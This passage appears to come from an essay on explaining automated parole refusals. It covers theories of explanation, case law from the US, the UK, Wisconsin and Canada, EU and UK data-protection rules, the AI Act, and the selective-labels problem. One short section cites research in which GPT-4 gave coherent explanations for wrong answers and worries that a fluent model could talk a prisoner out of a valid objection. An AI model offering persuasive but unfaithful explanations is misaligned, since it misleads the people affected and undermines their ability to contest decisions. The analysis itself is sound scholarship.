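| Dignitarian | It treats the person as a rational agent who takes part in the case | Specific reasons to argue with, even if they only approximate how the system works |
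| Relational | It treats the person as an equal whose views deserve attention | Specific and easy to understand |

The theories differ most on whether an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it names the factors that determined the decision. Someone who wants to correct errors needs a faithful explanation, because disputing a factor that played no part will not fix anything. On the dignitarian view, a plausible explanation may be enough. Litigants contest the reasons a judge gives without investigating whether mood or upbringing influenced the decision, so some philosophers consider it a double standard to demand more from software.

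Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that a clear, friendly and false explanation could leave a discriminatory system in place while the people it harms feel that someone has listened to them. They favour the relational theory, but add that litigants must have a real chance of finding errors, so explanations should be faithful as well as specific and understandable. To get such explanations, they would accept a simpler model even if it were sometimes less accurate.

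Other scholars say that this expects too much of ordinary people, most of whom could not audit an AI system with any amount of information. That is a fair objection for a neural network with millions of parameters, but it applies much less to Doyle's score, which he can check by adding up five numbers. It therefore supports using simple scores more than it counts against explanations. The loss of accuracy is a more serious problem. If a simpler score wrongly classed ten more people in every thousand as high risk, those ten would lose their freedom for the sake of explanations that benefit everyone. Metikoš and van Domselaar suggest that effective challenges might make up the difference, but they have no figures. There may be no loss of accuracy, since Rudin, a machine-learning researcher whom they cite, argues that simple models can predict reoffending as well as opaque ones.

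### What a speaker adds

Suppose Doyle already has a letter that lists his points correctly and gives the legislature's reasons for the cut-off. An official who met him could also answer his questions, listen to his reply, endorse the refusal and take the blame if it proved wrong. A letter can do little of this, but a language model that converses can do more.

The official has least to offer in answering questions. A model could go through the items with Doyle whenever he liked and recalculate his score without the disciplinary finding, and anyone could check its arithmetic. The model would do worse at explaining a human board's refusal, because most of the members' thinking is not in the file, and a model that claimed to report it would be guessing. The members can at least say what they believed their reasons were.

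The model could also record Doyle's reply. If he said that the phone was his cellmate's, it could ask who else had used the cell and pass the answers to an investigator. So a prisoner can get an error corrected without talking to a person, as long as someone acts on what he says. But the relational theory also gives weight to what philosophers call voice, which means that those in authority listen attentively to a person even when nothing he says can change the outcome. The model is not one of the people keeping Doyle in prison, so it cannot show him that they take him seriously, even if it seems more patient and attentive than a tired official.

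A model can produce the sentence "I believe this refusal is right", but if Tasioulas is correct that software cannot commit itself to anything, the model has not endorsed the refusal. In that case endorsement needs a person, but it doesn't follow that it needs a meeting. Two board members who sign their reasons have endorsed them, and Doyle can receive the signed reasons by post.

If an official assures Doyle that the record is sound and it turns out to be false, he can also blame her, complain about her and expect an apology. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), a chapter on automated legal decisions, describes a robot programmed to look remorseful on its way to jail. Its remorse would be simulated, and no one could really punish it. The chapter also reports a warning by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that companies might use robots as "liability shields".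 A parole agency could use a talking model in the same way. Doyle could still blame the agency, but he would find it harder to identify anyone there who had made a mistake about him.

A human speaker therefore matters most for endorsement and blame. For either of these, she must have had something to do with the refusal.

### The spokesperson problem

Many of the officials who might explain an automated refusal would have had no part in the decision and could not change it. A parole officer, for example, might know every item in Doyle's score but have no power over the decision. Arroyo's building manager, by contrast, could have accepted Mikhail but did not know what was on his supposed record.

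Suppose Doyle tells this officer that the phone was not his, and she believes him. If she says so, she undermines the refusal she came to explain. If she defends the refusal, she is giving reasons she does not accept, and Doyle is mistaken if he takes them as her own. Even if she sincerely thinks the software is right, she agrees only as a bystander might. Doyle also cannot fairly blame her for the result. A person should be better than a language model at giving sincere reasons and bearing blame, but this officer is hardly better at either, and she probably knows less than the model does about the score.

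The officer could still help Doyle by explaining the refusal to him. A doctor may have to explain a laboratory's finding of incurable cancer, which she did not cause and cannot change, but she can see what the patient has failed to take in and can stay with him. Few patients would rather get the news from a printout. Nobody has to justify a tumour, but the state is keeping Doyle in prison, so he is entitled to ask it for a justification as well as sympathy. Sympathy without a justification can even work against him, if it leaves him feeling fairly treated and less inclined to complain. Metikoš and van Domselaar call explanations of this kind "procedural sedatives".

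A state could partly fix the officer's position by letting her correct a false record, send the case back with an objection that someone in authority must answer, or suspend the refusal while she made inquiries. Any of these powers would give her decisions of her own to answer for. The federal parole examiner, who recommends but does not decide, is already in a better position than someone who only speaks for the decision-maker, because he can honestly defend the recommendation as his own.

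This repair invites the objection that the argument for a duty of human explanation seems to be an argument for human review. An explainer with no power over the refusal cannot answer for it, and one with the power to change it is really a reviewer. The objection is largely right. A powerless explainer can still help a prisoner understand a refusal, which may matter a great deal for some prisoners, such as those who read badly. But if the state wants someone to justify the refusal to Doyle, it has to give that person some say in the decision.

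### The wrong kind of reason

Even an explainer with such powers might have no adequate explanation to give for the original decision. Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that software decides on the wrong kind of basis, so its rulings lack a proper rationale even when they match a good judge's word for word.

Afrouzi imagines a Martian who can predict every ruling from the positions of physical particles, and a "syntax monster" who can do it from patterns in earlier texts. People make both of them judges, and one orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the true answer is that the particles, or the texts, were arranged in such a way that a human judge would have issued this order. Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away, because he asked for a reason to pay and was given a cause or a correlation. A human judge's reason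 might be a bad one, but it would at least be an attempt to justify the order. In Afrouzi's view, AI systems that work from correlations in data are in the same position as the monster, however accurate they become.

Eugene Volokh anticipates the point. He would accept software as a judge if its opinions were persuasive enough, and he asks only that it give reasons supporting its decision, not that it explain how it reached the decision. Afrouzi replies that people could write supporting reasons for the Martian's rulings too, and the rulings would still be based on particles. He adds that many cases have no single right answer before the judge decides, and that the result is right partly because it was reached by weighing reasons. Parole has many such cases. A board could not discover as a fact whether release would belittle a killing, so if nobody weighed the matter, it is hard to see what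 would make the answer right.

In Doyle's case, the argument depends on what the software does. If it was trained on past files to predict the board's vote, the true answer to his question would be that boards usually refuse men with files like his, which is no reason to keep him in prison. If it applied a statutory cut-off of 8 points, the true answer would be that he has 8 points and the legislature considers people with that score too dangerous to release. Doyle may think this a poor reason, but it is offered as a justification for detaining him. Afrouzi's objection is much stronger against software that imitates a board than against a published rule. The objection has no force against the forecast of "40 in 100" alone. Afrouzi himself says the syntax monster could replace an economist who predicts markets, because nobody expects a prediction to have a moral basis.

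Critics can reply that a judge's rulings come from neurons, which do not weigh reasons either. Afrouzi answers that neurons correspond to the current in a computer's circuits, and that the software's statistics should be compared with the judge's conscious reasoning, which is what matters. Yet he also allows that an AI system might understand its judgments and even become conscious. So he needs an argument that a system built on correlations could never weigh reasons, but he comes close to assuming this.

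He is troubled by the objection that jurors keep their reasons secret and may vote for different ones. He suggests that juries settle facts, which may need no moral rationale, or that each vote has a rationale even if the verdict has none, but he is not sure that either reply succeeds. Parole boards raise the same difficulty. If five members of the Arkansas board vote to refuse a man parole for five different reasons, a single paragraph of reasons may not accurately explain any of their votes.

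### Explanations that restrain nobody

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by identifying four functions that reasons serve in law. They argue that explanations generated for a machine's decisions fail at three of these functions and serve the fourth too well.

Requiring reasons is supposed to improve decisions by making decision-makers slow down, think again and protect their reputations, but none of this applies to software. Reasons are also supposed to support due process by giving people grounds for a challenge. However, the usual techniques for explaining a complex model yield only an approximation that an expert must interpret, and the organisation that supplies the explanation often has an interest in the challenge failing. Finally, giving reasons is a way to respect the autonomy of both the decision-maker and the person affected. When software decides, there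 is no human decision-maker whose judgment the reasons could express, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that a machine can acknowledge the humanity of the person it affects, though they leave that question open.

The remaining argument is that reasons give a decision authority, because people accept decisions more readily when they are explained. Machines may be better than officials at gaining this acceptance. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, gave coherent explanations even for wrong answers. They also cite a study in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. Language models have since become more fluent, which makes it a more pressing worry that one might persuade Doyle to drop a valid objection.

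The case is weaker against simple scores. An itemised list of Doyle's points is exact, can be understood without an expert, and would help him in a challenge. A duty to explain could also restrain the people who design a score. Legislators who had to defend three points for an arrest at 17 might assign only one. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention such effects but expect them to be small, and say the effects need more study. They also admit that they have no alternative. If a state kept the software and stopped explaining its refusals, Doyle would lose his best chance of discovering a false record. Their argument is therefore a better reason to doubt automated refusals than to withhold explanations of them.

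It also applies to boards that have a machine write their reasons. Members who must write their own reasons sometimes find that they cannot defend the vote they planned to cast. If they vote first and have a language model draft the reasons, the prisoner receives a more persuasive letter, but the members don't find out whether they could have defended the vote themselves.

### Why a hearing, a judgment, an explanation and an appeal belong together

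*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* offers a way to avoid the spokesperson problem by no longer treating explanation as a separate service. The chapter argues that, in all but the most trivial or routine cases, a person facing the power of the state should have a chance to explain his case, a judgment by a human being, an explanation of that judgment, and an appeal. It cites the American principle that the one who hears must be the one who decides, and objects to giving people "mere functionary roles" in which they collect data for machines with more authority.

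Each of these protections is worth less without the others. If Doyle gets a hearing but no explanation, he does not know what to say at the next one. If he gets an explanation but no appeal, he can see the mistake about the phone but can do nothing about it. If he gets an appeal but no explanation, he has to guess what to challenge. And if someone other than the person who hears him makes the decision, he may persuade her and still lose.

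Much of the existing parole system would fail this standard, including the state boards that decide from papers alone and the federal system of dividing work between an examiner and a commissioner. A defender of software could fairly object that this chapter's standard for automated parole is stricter than the one states apply to their boards. Consistency requires applying the same standard to both. That would be expensive, and a state with a fixed budget might have to hear each prisoner less often, which is a real loss to someone waiting for a first hearing.

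The chapter also firmly opposes letting people sell these protections. Its hypothetical example is a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a machine-learning program monitor their social media and end their benefits without appeal. The chapter argues that courts should reject such bargains. A parole agency might similarly offer an earlier decision to any prisoner who accepts his score and gives up his hearing. Forbidding this seems paternalistic, since a man with a low score could benefit, but his choice would affect other prisoners. Rubel and colleagues note that a job applicant may be afraid to ask for a human decision in case the employer takes her for a troublemaker. If every prisoner with a low score took the offer, a parole board might likewise start to treat a request for a hearing as a bad sign. That would hurt Doyle, who would have to request one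 because of his 8 points.

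## What the law requires: hearings, reasons and limits on automated decisions

*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* proposes keeping a hearing, a human judgment, an explanation and an appeal together, but few legal systems guarantee a prisoner all four. Judges developed parole law around boards and assumed that people would make the decisions. Legislators wrote the rules on automated decisions later, mostly with lenders, employers and public offices in mind. A prisoner challenging an automated parole refusal might need both bodies of law, though neither fits such a case very well.

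### A hope of release

American constitutional law gives a prisoner seeking parole the least protection. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a class action by prisoners who had been refused parole in Nebraska. The state's parole board read each prisoner's file and interviewed him at least once a year, and he could present letters and statements. If the board thought he was not ready, it told him why and suggested what to work on. If he looked like a good candidate, it held a second hearing, where he could call witnesses and bring a lawyer but could not hear or cross-examine the witnesses against him. A lower court had ordered the board to provide more, including a formal hearing for every eligible prisoner and a full written account of the facts behind each refusal.

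The Fourteenth Amendment bars a state from depriving anyone of liberty without due process of law, so the prisoners first had to show that they had a liberty that the state could take away. Chief Justice Burger, writing for five justices, held that the mere existence of parole does not give them one. A valid conviction has already taken away a prisoner's liberty, and a state need not offer parole at all. Burger contrasted prisoners seeking parole with parolees facing return to prison, who may have jobs and family lives to lose. He also thought the two decisions differed in kind, because whether a parolee broke his conditions is a question of fact, while no set of facts obliges a board to grant parole. The board has to judge "what a man is and what he may become", a phrase Burger took from the legal scholar Sanford Kadish.

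Nebraska's statute said the board "shall" release an eligible prisoner unless it found one of four reasons against it. Burger accepted that this wording, largely because of "shall", gave prisoners an expectation of release with some constitutional protection, but he thought Nebraska already did enough to protect it. Because the decision rested mostly on the file, he thought formal hearings would prevent very few errors, and that requiring a summary of the evidence would make the process too much like a trial. He also feared that states might give up parole if courts made it burdensome, and mentioned that Maine had repealed its system.

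Four justices believed that any parole system gives prisoners a protected interest, however the statute is worded. Three of them, led by Thurgood Marshall, would also have required the board to state the essential facts behind a refusal. The four were outvoted, so a prisoner's federal rights depend on the wording of his state's parole statute. Federal appeals courts have since found that the parole laws of Alabama, Georgia and Texas create no protected interest. This helps explain why boards in those states can refuse parole to people they have never met.

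Burger's reasoning applies poorly to an automated refusal. He required little of the board because its decision rested on impressions it could not set out as findings. If a statute kept everyone with 8 points in prison, Martin Doyle's refusal would rest on five facts, and he could dispute the finding about the phone just as a parolee can dispute that he missed a curfew. That is a good argument for giving him more process than the Nebraska prisoners got. A state could answer that its statute gives a man with 8 points no expectation of release for the Constitution to protect. *Greenholtz* does not settle which argument is right. Burger noted that a file might contain false adverse information, but he did not pursue the problem because the prisoners had not complained about access to their files.

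### Reasons that the evidence may not support

Requiring a parole board to give reasons does not ensure that those reasons are good. California's courts will uphold a refusal only if "some evidence" supports the conclusion that the prisoner is currently dangerous. In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether federal courts could enforce that rule.

Damon Cooke was serving seven years to life for attempted murder. In 2002 the board refused him parole because of the callousness of the crime, three incidents of misconduct, and his failure to learn a trade or take full part in rehabilitation. It dismissed a favourable psychological report as not credible because the report contained errors. In a second case, the board found Elijah Clay suitable for release, but the governor overruled it, partly because he thought Clay's plans for work and housing were unrealistic. A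 federal appeals court ruled for both men. In Cooke's case, it found no evidence that he would be a threat.

The justices reversed, with no dissent. The "some evidence" rule is part of California law, so California's courts are responsible for applying it. The federal Constitution entitled the two men to a chance to be heard and a statement of reasons. Both had spoken at their hearings, had seen their records beforehand and knew why they were still in prison. The justices said that this "should have been the beginning and the end" of the matter for a federal court. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court they had reversed, later rejected another California prisoner's claim because the required procedures are "minimal".

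Under federal law, a parole board may have to state its reasons, but no federal court will ask whether the evidence supports them. Neither ruling addresses whether the stated reasons must be the real ones. If two board members voted to refuse Doyle parole and then signed a statement of reasons that a language model had drafted, they would apparently have met the federal minimum. State law can be stricter. New York, for example, requires the board to give its reasons in detail.

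### A hearing even for Adam

The UK Supreme Court took a different view of what hearings are for in *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013). Michael Osborn left prison on licence, the British term for supervised release, in February 2009 and was back in prison the same day. He had reached his hostel 20 minutes late, and officials reported a remark that suggested he was about to get hold of a gun. James Reilly had served the minimum term of an indeterminate sentence, and his prison offences included possessing a knife and disobeying orders. He said he had taken the knife from another prisoner to prevent trouble, and had disobeyed orders because he was epileptic and did not want to be near heavy machinery. The board decided their cases, and a third man's, on paper and refused all three an oral hearing.

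Lord Reed, with whom the other four judges agreed, held that the board must hold an oral hearing whenever fairness to the prisoner requires one, and that the courts ultimately decide when it does. Fairness will often require a hearing if important facts are in dispute, if board members need to see and question the prisoner to judge his risk, or if he needs to question those who reported on him. The need for a hearing does not depend on his chances of release. If the board is in doubt, it should hold one.

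Burger saw the function of legal process as reducing the risk of error. The judge who first heard Osborn's claim had taken a similar view, which Lord Reed rejected. Lord Reed agreed that hearings lead to better decisions, but added that they also help keep officials within the law and show respect for people whose rights a decision affects, who should be able to take part if they have something relevant to say. He illustrated the point with an eighteenth-century judge's remark that even God heard Adam before passing sentence, although God was omniscient and the hearing could not have improved the decision.

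The remark about Adam makes the same point as the example of the equally accurate machine. If even a judge who cannot err should listen first, then better forecasts do not remove the duty to hear Doyle. It is less clear that a person must do the listening. Lord Reed quoted the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who wrote that applying a norm to someone involves "paying attention to a point of view". Anyone who doubts that software can do this will conclude that it cannot hold the hearing, but the judges did not have to consider whether software could hold one.

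Lord Reed also cited research in which prisoners who thought the board's procedures unfair felt anger and despair, and lost motivation and respect for authority. Refusing hearings to save money may therefore be a false economy, especially since a wrong decision is expensive whether the board overestimates or underestimates the risk. The UKSC Blog predicted many more hearings and an end to the trend towards paper decisions. The Parole Board's *Practice Guidance for Oral Hearings* (2013) conceded that board members had often treated a request for a hearing as a challenge to the paper decision, when they should have asked separately whether fairness required one. A hearing may still not change the outcome. Reilly had already had one in May 2011, and the board refused to release him.

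### A secret formula at sentencing

None of these three rulings depended on a risk score. The best-known American decision on scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016), is about sentencing. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and using a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk ratings on all three COMPAS scales and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

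Loomis objected that Northpointe keeps its formula secret, so he could not check his score; that the score described a group, while he had a right to an individual sentence; and that it took account of his sex. The court rejected all three objections. He had seen the score and a list of 21 answers about his record, and could have corrected any that were wrong. The sentence was individual because the judge had other reasons for it. The court thought that a score that left out sex would misclassify both men and women, because men reoffend more often.

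The first of these answers is the weakest. Unlike Doyle, who can check his whole score, Loomis could check only that the report had the right facts, such as the number of arrests. He could not find out how much each arrest counted, or whether it should have counted that much. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was uneasy enough to require a written warning in future reports that the formula is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest they rate minorities' risk too high, that nobody had validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score.

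Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. It is hard to see how a court of appeal could tell the difference. Loomis's judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the higher court accepted this, though no one could have tested it. Justice Abrahamson also complained that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides at the hearing how COMPAS works and got few answers, yet had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief about it.

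The limits in *Loomis* do not protect prisoners seeking parole. According to the warning about sentencing, COMPAS was meant for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole. The judges also observed that many routine prison decisions may not carry the same due process protections as a sentence. A Wisconsin prisoner refused parole on the basis of his COMPAS score would need a different argument to challenge the refusal.

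### Whether the score works for this prisoner

Wisconsin's judges responded to the missing validation study by requiring a warning, but Canada's highest court held that prison officials had to do more. Jeffrey Ewert, who is serving two life sentences, is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He challenged five psychological and actuarial tools because researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. According to the Yellowhead Institute (2018), he could have applied for day parole from 1996 and full parole from 1999 but chose not to, so the case did not involve a parole refusal. But the Correctional Service of Canada, which ran the tests, also decides whether to recommend to the parole board that a prisoner be released. Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* lists parole hearings among the things the test results can affect.

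The Supreme Court of Canada decided *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) under a statute that requires the correctional service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. Seven of the nine judges held that a test result is information about an offender, and that the service had broken the statute. It had long known of concerns that the tests were culturally biased and could have researched them, but it did nothing and kept using the tests. The two dissenters thought the statute was about record-keeping and only required the service to record Ewert's test scores correctly.

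In Doyle's case, the dissenters would ask whether the clerk had entered the right facts and added them up properly. The majority would also ask whether the state had reason to believe that 8 points means the same for people of Doyle's background as for the prisoners it used to develop the score. If 25% of people of his background who score 8 reoffend, rather than 40%, the board gets false information about him even when the total is correct.

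The Supreme Court rejected Ewert's claims that the tools violated his constitutional rights to liberty and equality, because he had no evidence that they overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. It granted only a declaration that the service had failed in its duty. This outcome seems unsatisfactory because the service had the means to test its tools for bias, which a prisoner did not, and its failure to do so helped it defeat his constitutional claims.

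### Not the sole basis

In *Loomis*, the judges limited how much of a sentencing decision may rest on a score, but only for Wisconsin's courts. The idea of a general limit on decisions by software comes largely from France. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a government plan to link files on citizens through a single identity number, and the outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on automated processing that profiled his personality. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

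The version now in force keeps the stricter rule for courts. This matters for parole because in France specialised judges decide whether to grant it, and they must give reasons. On a natural reading, a French judge may not keep someone in prison even partly because of a computed personality profile. Lawyers could still argue about whether Doyle's score, which adds up ages, convictions and breaches of rules, assesses personality.

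Most of Europe adopted the weaker rule, a right to human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, and when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In these cases Article 22 guarantees only human review, although people often describe it as a right to a human decision.

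The word "solely" appears to let an organisation avoid the rule easily, by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends and saying that a person decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

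The judges disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the duty to give people in OQ's position the information they needed would have fallen on the bank, which did not have it, and not on the credit agency, which did.

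Under the ruling, how much the score affects a decision matters more than who signs it. By that standard, if a parole board refused nearly everyone with 8 points, its decisions would in effect be automated, even if its members voted each time. The judges did not explain how heavily a decision-maker must rely on a score to meet this standard. A board that follows the score in 95% of cases probably does, and one that follows it in 60% probably does not, but the cases in between are unclear. Members could also agree with the score often because they think for themselves and usually reach the same result, so a court would need to know how they work as well as how often they agree with it.

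### A phone contract for ten euros

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025 the same court explained this right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the agency's software rated CK a poor credit risk. CK wanted to know why, and the agency would not give a sufficient answer even after an Austrian court found that it must.

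The judges held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to CK's data to reach this result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Sending someone the algorithm, or a description of every step in the calculation, does not meet the duty, because most people could not understand it. One acceptable method would be a counterfactual, which tells the person how far a change in the data would have changed the result.

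On this reading, an explanation has to be faithful as well as intelligible, which is close to what Metikoš and van Domselaar ask for. The judges also treated secrecy quite differently from the court in *Loomis*. If a company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation in each case. National law cannot put trade secrecy first in every case. However, nobody has to meet the customer, so the company can explain the decision in a good letter.

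### Prisoners come under a different law

A prisoner in the EU who is refused parole cannot use either of these rulings directly. The GDPR does not apply when authorities process personal data for "the execution of criminal penalties", which naturally covers deciding how much of a sentence someone serves in prison. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead, and EU countries implement it through their own legislation.

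Under Article 11 of the directive, countries must prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect him. Countries may make exceptions by law, but the law must include safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. A legislature could therefore allow automated parole refusals if prisoners such as Doyle could have a person look at their cases afterwards. Countries can also give prisoners more protection than the directive requires, as France does with its rule for courts.

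The directive's right of access includes no equivalent of the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision. Its preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but a preamble helps courts interpret a law and does not create rights. Under these two laws, therefore, someone refused a €10 phone contract has a stronger claim to an explanation than someone refused parole. A prisoner may have a stronger claim under his country's parole law. He might also argue that a score on which the parole board draws strongly is already a decision under Article 11 of the directive, since the wording is so similar to Article 22 of the GDPR, but the SCHUFA judgment interpreted only the GDPR.

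### The AI Act, from December 2027

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to people who build or use AI systems, and it lists assessing the risk that someone will reoffend as a high-risk use. The listing refers to law enforcement authorities, which the Act defines broadly enough to include bodies that carry out criminal penalties. It would normally cover a parole authority that used AI to score prisoners.

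Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Under Article 26, the authority using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and power to carry it out. These articles do not require a person to decide each case. The preamble says that final decisions in the courts should remain human, but this is guidance on interpretation. The Act largely assumes that officials with these powers can correct a system's mistakes, but whether they do so in practice is an empirical question.

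Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if people made them. It would therefore cover a prisoner whose board had only consulted a score, whereas Article 11 of the directive probably would not. The authority that used the system must give the explanation, and can do so in writing. EU or national law can limit the right.

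Simple scores may fall outside all of these rules. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce its output, and the preamble excludes systems that only follow rules set by people. If legislators chose the points in Doyle's table themselves, the software that adds them up is probably not AI. If statisticians derived the points from past cases, lawyers could argue either way. It may make sense to regulate simple scores less because they are easier to check, but a simple score can keep someone in prison for just as long as a complex one.

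Since February 2025, the Act has also banned the use of AI in the EU to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. Its list of high-risk uses includes reoffending scores that do not rest solely on profiling, so legislators clearly expected some of these scores to remain legal. A score that relies on proven convictions is arguably one of them.

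The duties for high-risk uses of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a few days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, so a prisoner could hardly use it before then either. As of October 2026, the Law Enforcement Directive is still the main EU law on automated parole refusals.

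### Britain allows more automation

Britain kept its versions of both European laws after leaving the EU but has since relaxed them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on solely automated decisions with new rules, which have been in force since February 2026. In criminal justice, a decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Authorities may make such decisions if they give the person information about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A stricter rule remains for sensitive data, which includes ethnicity and health but not criminal records.

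The authority may set these safeguards aside for reasons such as avoiding prejudice to the execution of criminal penalties. It must then itself reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. So a person must be available to reconsider every significant automated decision in criminal justice, but only after software has made it. A prisoner might spend some weeks in prison because of a score before anyone looked at his case.

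In England, separate statutes still give parole decisions to the Parole Board, and *Osborn* still governs when the board must hold a hearing. To let software refuse parole, Parliament would have to change parole law as well as data protection law. *Osborn* relies mainly on the common law, which Parliament can override. For some prisoners, including those who have served the minimum term of a life sentence, the European Convention on Human Rights also requires a court or similar independent body to rule on their detention. Judges have not had to decide whether a program could be a court, though it would be strange to call it one.

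### Canada's impact levels

Canada has the clearest requirement of a human decision. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019, and the government revised it most recently in 2025. It covers systems that assist officials' judgment as well as those that replace it. Before a department starts using a system, it fills in a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and effects, and the answers produce a score that places the system on one of four impact levels. (The protections against risk scores thus depend on a risk score with cut-offs.)

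At levels I and II, where effects are mild or easy to reverse, software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must be involved at specific points and a person must make the final decision. The department must also give a meaningful explanation with any refusal. Two more years in prison cannot be reversed, so software for parole refusals ought to be rated level III or IV, though the department completes the questionnaire itself. The directive also requires departments to test their data for unintended bias before they start, which is roughly what the prison service failed to do in *Ewert*.

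The directive is an instruction from the government to its own departments, and the government can change it without a vote in Parliament. It does not bind provincial parole boards or specify how much the person making the final decision must do. An official who approved forty recommendations in an hour would formally be making the final decisions, and there is no equivalent of the SCHUFA ruling under which the software would count as the decision-maker.

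The table sets out the position in October 2026.

| Regime | Must a person decide? | Must a person review? | Must anyone explain? | Does it cover parole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | Courts have assumed a board but not ruled on software | No | Yes, with brief reasons, where state law creates an expectation of release | Yes, but the protection varies by state |
| English parole law | Yes, the Parole Board | Oral hearing when fairness requires it | Yes, written reasons | Yes |
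| Wisconsin rules on COMPAS | Yes, a judge | No separate review | Yes, the judge gives independent reasons | No, only sentencing |
| Canadian duty of accuracy | No | No, but officials must check that tools work | No | Indirectly, through test results that boards may see |
| French data protection law | Yes, in court decisions | No separate review | Judges give reasons under other law | Yes, because judges decide on parole |
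| GDPR | Yes, unless a contract, consent or a law allows automation | On request, if a contract or consent is the ground | Yes, the procedure actually applied | No |
| Law Enforcement Directive | Yes, unless a law allows automation | On request, if a law allows automation | Only the preamble mentions it | Yes |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | No | A person must be able to oversee and override the system | Yes, on request | Yes, if the score counts as AI |
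| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Generally no; stricter for sensitive data | Yes, on request or by automatic reconsideration | Information about the decision, with exceptions | Yes, alongside parole law |
| Canadian directive on automated decisions | Yes, at levels III and IV | Human involvement during the process at levels III and IV | Yes, with every refusal at levels III and IV | Yes, for federal bodies |

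## Comparisons of human and statistical judgment on past cases

Huq's case against a general right to a human decision depends largely on the claim that software forecasts better than people do. Researchers usually test this claim on cases that judges or parole boards decided years ago. They check which of the released people the police later arrested, and train a statistical model on some of the cases. They then use the model to rank people in the remaining cases by risk, and compare the releases this ranking implies with the ones officials chose. The method is cheap and harms no one, because the model is not used to decide any cases. But when the ranking implies releasing someone whom officials kept in prison, researchers cannot check whether the police would have arrested that person after release.

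### Outcomes that nobody can see

Suppose a parole board heard 1,000 prisoners' cases and released 400 of them, and police arrested 80 of those released within three years. A model also limited to 400 releases would have selected 300 of the same prisoners and 100 whom the board refused.

| Who would release them | Prisoners | Arrests within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Both the board and the model | 300 | 45 |
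| Only the board | 100 | 35 |
| Only the model | 100 | unknown |

The board's choices led to 80 arrests. The model's would have led to 45, plus an unknown number among the 100 prisoners whom the model would have released but the board did not. If police had arrested 15 of those 100, the same rate as among the prisoners both would release, the model's total would have been 60, lower than the board's. With 35 arrests the totals would have been equal, and with 50 the model's would have been higher. This is the problem of selective labels. Researchers can observe reoffending only among people whom officials released, and officials did not choose those people at random.

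The model can estimate a rate for the last group from their files, but the board may have refused them because of something outside the file, such as a threat made during an interview. In that case they would be more dangerous than released prisoners with the same record, and the model's estimate would be too low. If the board simply disliked their manner, the estimate may be about right. Following these prisoners after their release does not show which explanation is correct, because by then they are older and have spent longer in prison.

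The gap matters much less for judging whether officials should have been stricter. The officials released everyone the model would newly refuse, so the researchers know what those people did next.

### Lenient judges and strict judges

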